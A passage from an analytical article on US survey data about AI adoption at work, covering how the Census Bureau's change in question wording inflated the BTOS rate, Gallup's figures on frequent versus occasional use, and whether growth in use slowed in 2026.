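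The paper's estimates have also changed a lot between versions. An earlier version put the rate for March 2025 at 43.2%, while the current one puts it at about 30% for the same period. Revisions that large make it hard to rely on the series to measure growth of a few percentage points.

Hartley and colleagues point out that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" also fell in late 2025. But searches could have fallen because people became regular users, who open the app or a bookmark instead of searching for the name. Gallup and the RPS both found continued growth using different questions and differently recruited panels, which is stronger evidence than one survey with simple weights.

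### Mistaking the Census Bureau's new wording for growth

The BTOS rate rose from about 10% to 17% in November 2025, when the Census Bureau broadened its question. Because the question changed, this rise of about 70% in a few weeks is not evidence that business use of AI grew that fast.

The firms' own forecasts make it unlikely that the jump in use was real. Under the old wording, about 14% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). If the jump had been real, firms would have passed that forecast almost immediately. The share expecting to use AI also jumped, to 21%, as it would if the new question covered more kinds of use.

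The mistake of treating the effect of new wording as growth is harder to notice over a longer period. Comparing October 2025 (about 10%) with October 2026 (24.6%) suggests that AI use grew by almost 150% in a year, but about half of the 14.6-point rise came from the new wording. Under the new wording alone, use grew 42% over 46 weeks. Poleg's *Firms using AI* charts the two wordings as separate series, which avoids the problem.

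### New users or heavier use?

In Gallup's data, all of the net growth over the past year was in frequent use.

| How often employees use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% | +6 |
| A few times a week | 13% | 16% | +3 |
| A few times a month or a few times a year | 22% | 21% | −1 |
| Once a year or less, or never | 55% | 47% | −8 |

The faster growth in frequent use is recent. Frequent users were 52% of all users in mid-2023 and 48% in mid-2025, so occasional use grew slightly faster than frequent use over those two years. By August 2026, 60% of users were frequent users, and the share who used AI daily had risen to 30%, from 20% in mid-2025.

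The table might seem to show that people who already used AI began using it more. But Gallup's quarterly rates are repeated cross-sections, meaning that each one is a snapshot of the workforce at the time, and they can't show who moved between groups. Between February and August 2026, frequent use rose from 28% to 32% and any use from 50% to 53%. At least two very different sets of changes would produce those figures:

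- 3% of employees start using AI occasionally, while 4% go from occasional to frequent use
- 4% of employees go straight from not using AI to using it frequently, while 1% give up occasional use

In the first case, all the new frequent users had used AI before, and in the second, none of them had.

Following the same people over time can separate these cases. By Makridis's figures, 28% of occasional users move up to frequent use from one Gallup survey to the next, and 23% of frequent users drop out of that group. At the February 2026 rates of use, each group would be about 6% of all employees. Frequent use rose by only two percentage points overall the following quarter. Many existing users start using AI more often, but many others cut back, or at least answer differently.

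Technology companies are the best example of heavier use without many new users. Kemp reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025, the share of the industry's employees who used AI at all rose one point, from 76% to 77%, while the share who used it frequently rose from 50% to 57%. Even if every new user immediately became a frequent user, most of the seven-point rise must have come from people who already used AI.

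The RPS found less change than Gallup did in how often people use AI. Allen's figures show that the share of workers using generative AI every workday grew by 32% in the year to November 2025, almost exactly as fast as the share using it at all. Someone who went from using it one day a week to four wouldn't affect either rate, so the RPS could be missing some of the change that Gallup found. But the share of working time that weekly users spend using AI has also barely changed, which suggests that the typical user isn't relying on it much more than before.

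### Did growth slow down in 2026?

The number of workers who use AI at all may be growing more slowly than in 2025, but the slowdown is small enough to be due to chance. Frequent use is still rising, and business adoption has sped up.

The case for a slowdown rests mainly on Gallup's last two results. Any use rose by 5 points between August 2025 and February 2026 but by only 3 in the next six months. If each rate has a margin of ±0.9 points, the margin on the difference between those two increases is

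√(0.9² + (2 × 0.9)² + 0.9²) ≈ 2.2 points

Any error in the February rate counts twice, because February is the end of one period and the start of the other. The two-point slowdown is therefore just within the margin of error. Rounding adds uncertainty, since the latest rise, from 52% to 53%, could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost two points. But many of Gallup's panel members probably answer more than one survey, which would make the changes somewhat more precise than this calculation suggests.

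Gallup's year-on-year growth seems to show a bigger slowdown, from 12 points in the second quarter of 2026 to 8 in the third. Most of that drop comes from the summer of 2025, when the share of workers using AI at all rose by five points in a single quarter. The third-quarter comparison no longer includes that rise.

The RPS also shows use growing slightly more slowly, by 4.5 points in the six months to May 2026 compared with 5.7 in the previous six months. Its samples are smaller than Gallup's, so this difference is well within the margin of error.

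Several earlier reports of a slowdown turned out to be premature. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported that adoption among Ramp's customers had stopped rising after ten months of growth. Adoption has since reached 56.8%, though a change in Ramp's method may account for part of the increase. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from BTOS data that the employment-weighted rate of AI use had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. That estimate used the old question about producing goods or services, so it could miss growth in other uses of AI. After Gallup's rate rose by only one point at the end of 2025, TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?* suggested that growth might be over, but the rate rose by four points in the next quarter.

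The BTOS gives the strongest evidence against a general slowdown. Its AI use rate rose by about 2.5 percentage points between November 2025 and early May 2026, then by about 5 points over the next six months. Lichtenberg reports that adoption in early November was 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Some of the acceleration may come from newer respondents who read the question more broadly, but the switch to "Super Intelligence" came too late to explain much of it.

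AI use may be growing more slowly among small firms. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, it rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. Lichtenberg also reports slower growth among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Most American firms are that small, so a lasting slowdown among them would soon hold back the national rate.

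Growth in AI use among workers will have to slow eventually, because the share who use it can't exceed 100% and AI is of little use in some jobs. Most occupations still look far from that limit. Bick and colleagues find that the share of workers who use generative AI reaches half in only 40% of occupations.

Two more Gallup surveys could settle whether the share of workers who use AI at all is growing more slowly. If each shows a rise of only one point, the share will be 55% in early 2027, up five points in a year. That would be less than half the 12-point rise in the year to the second quarter of 2026, a slowdown far too large for sampling error to explain.
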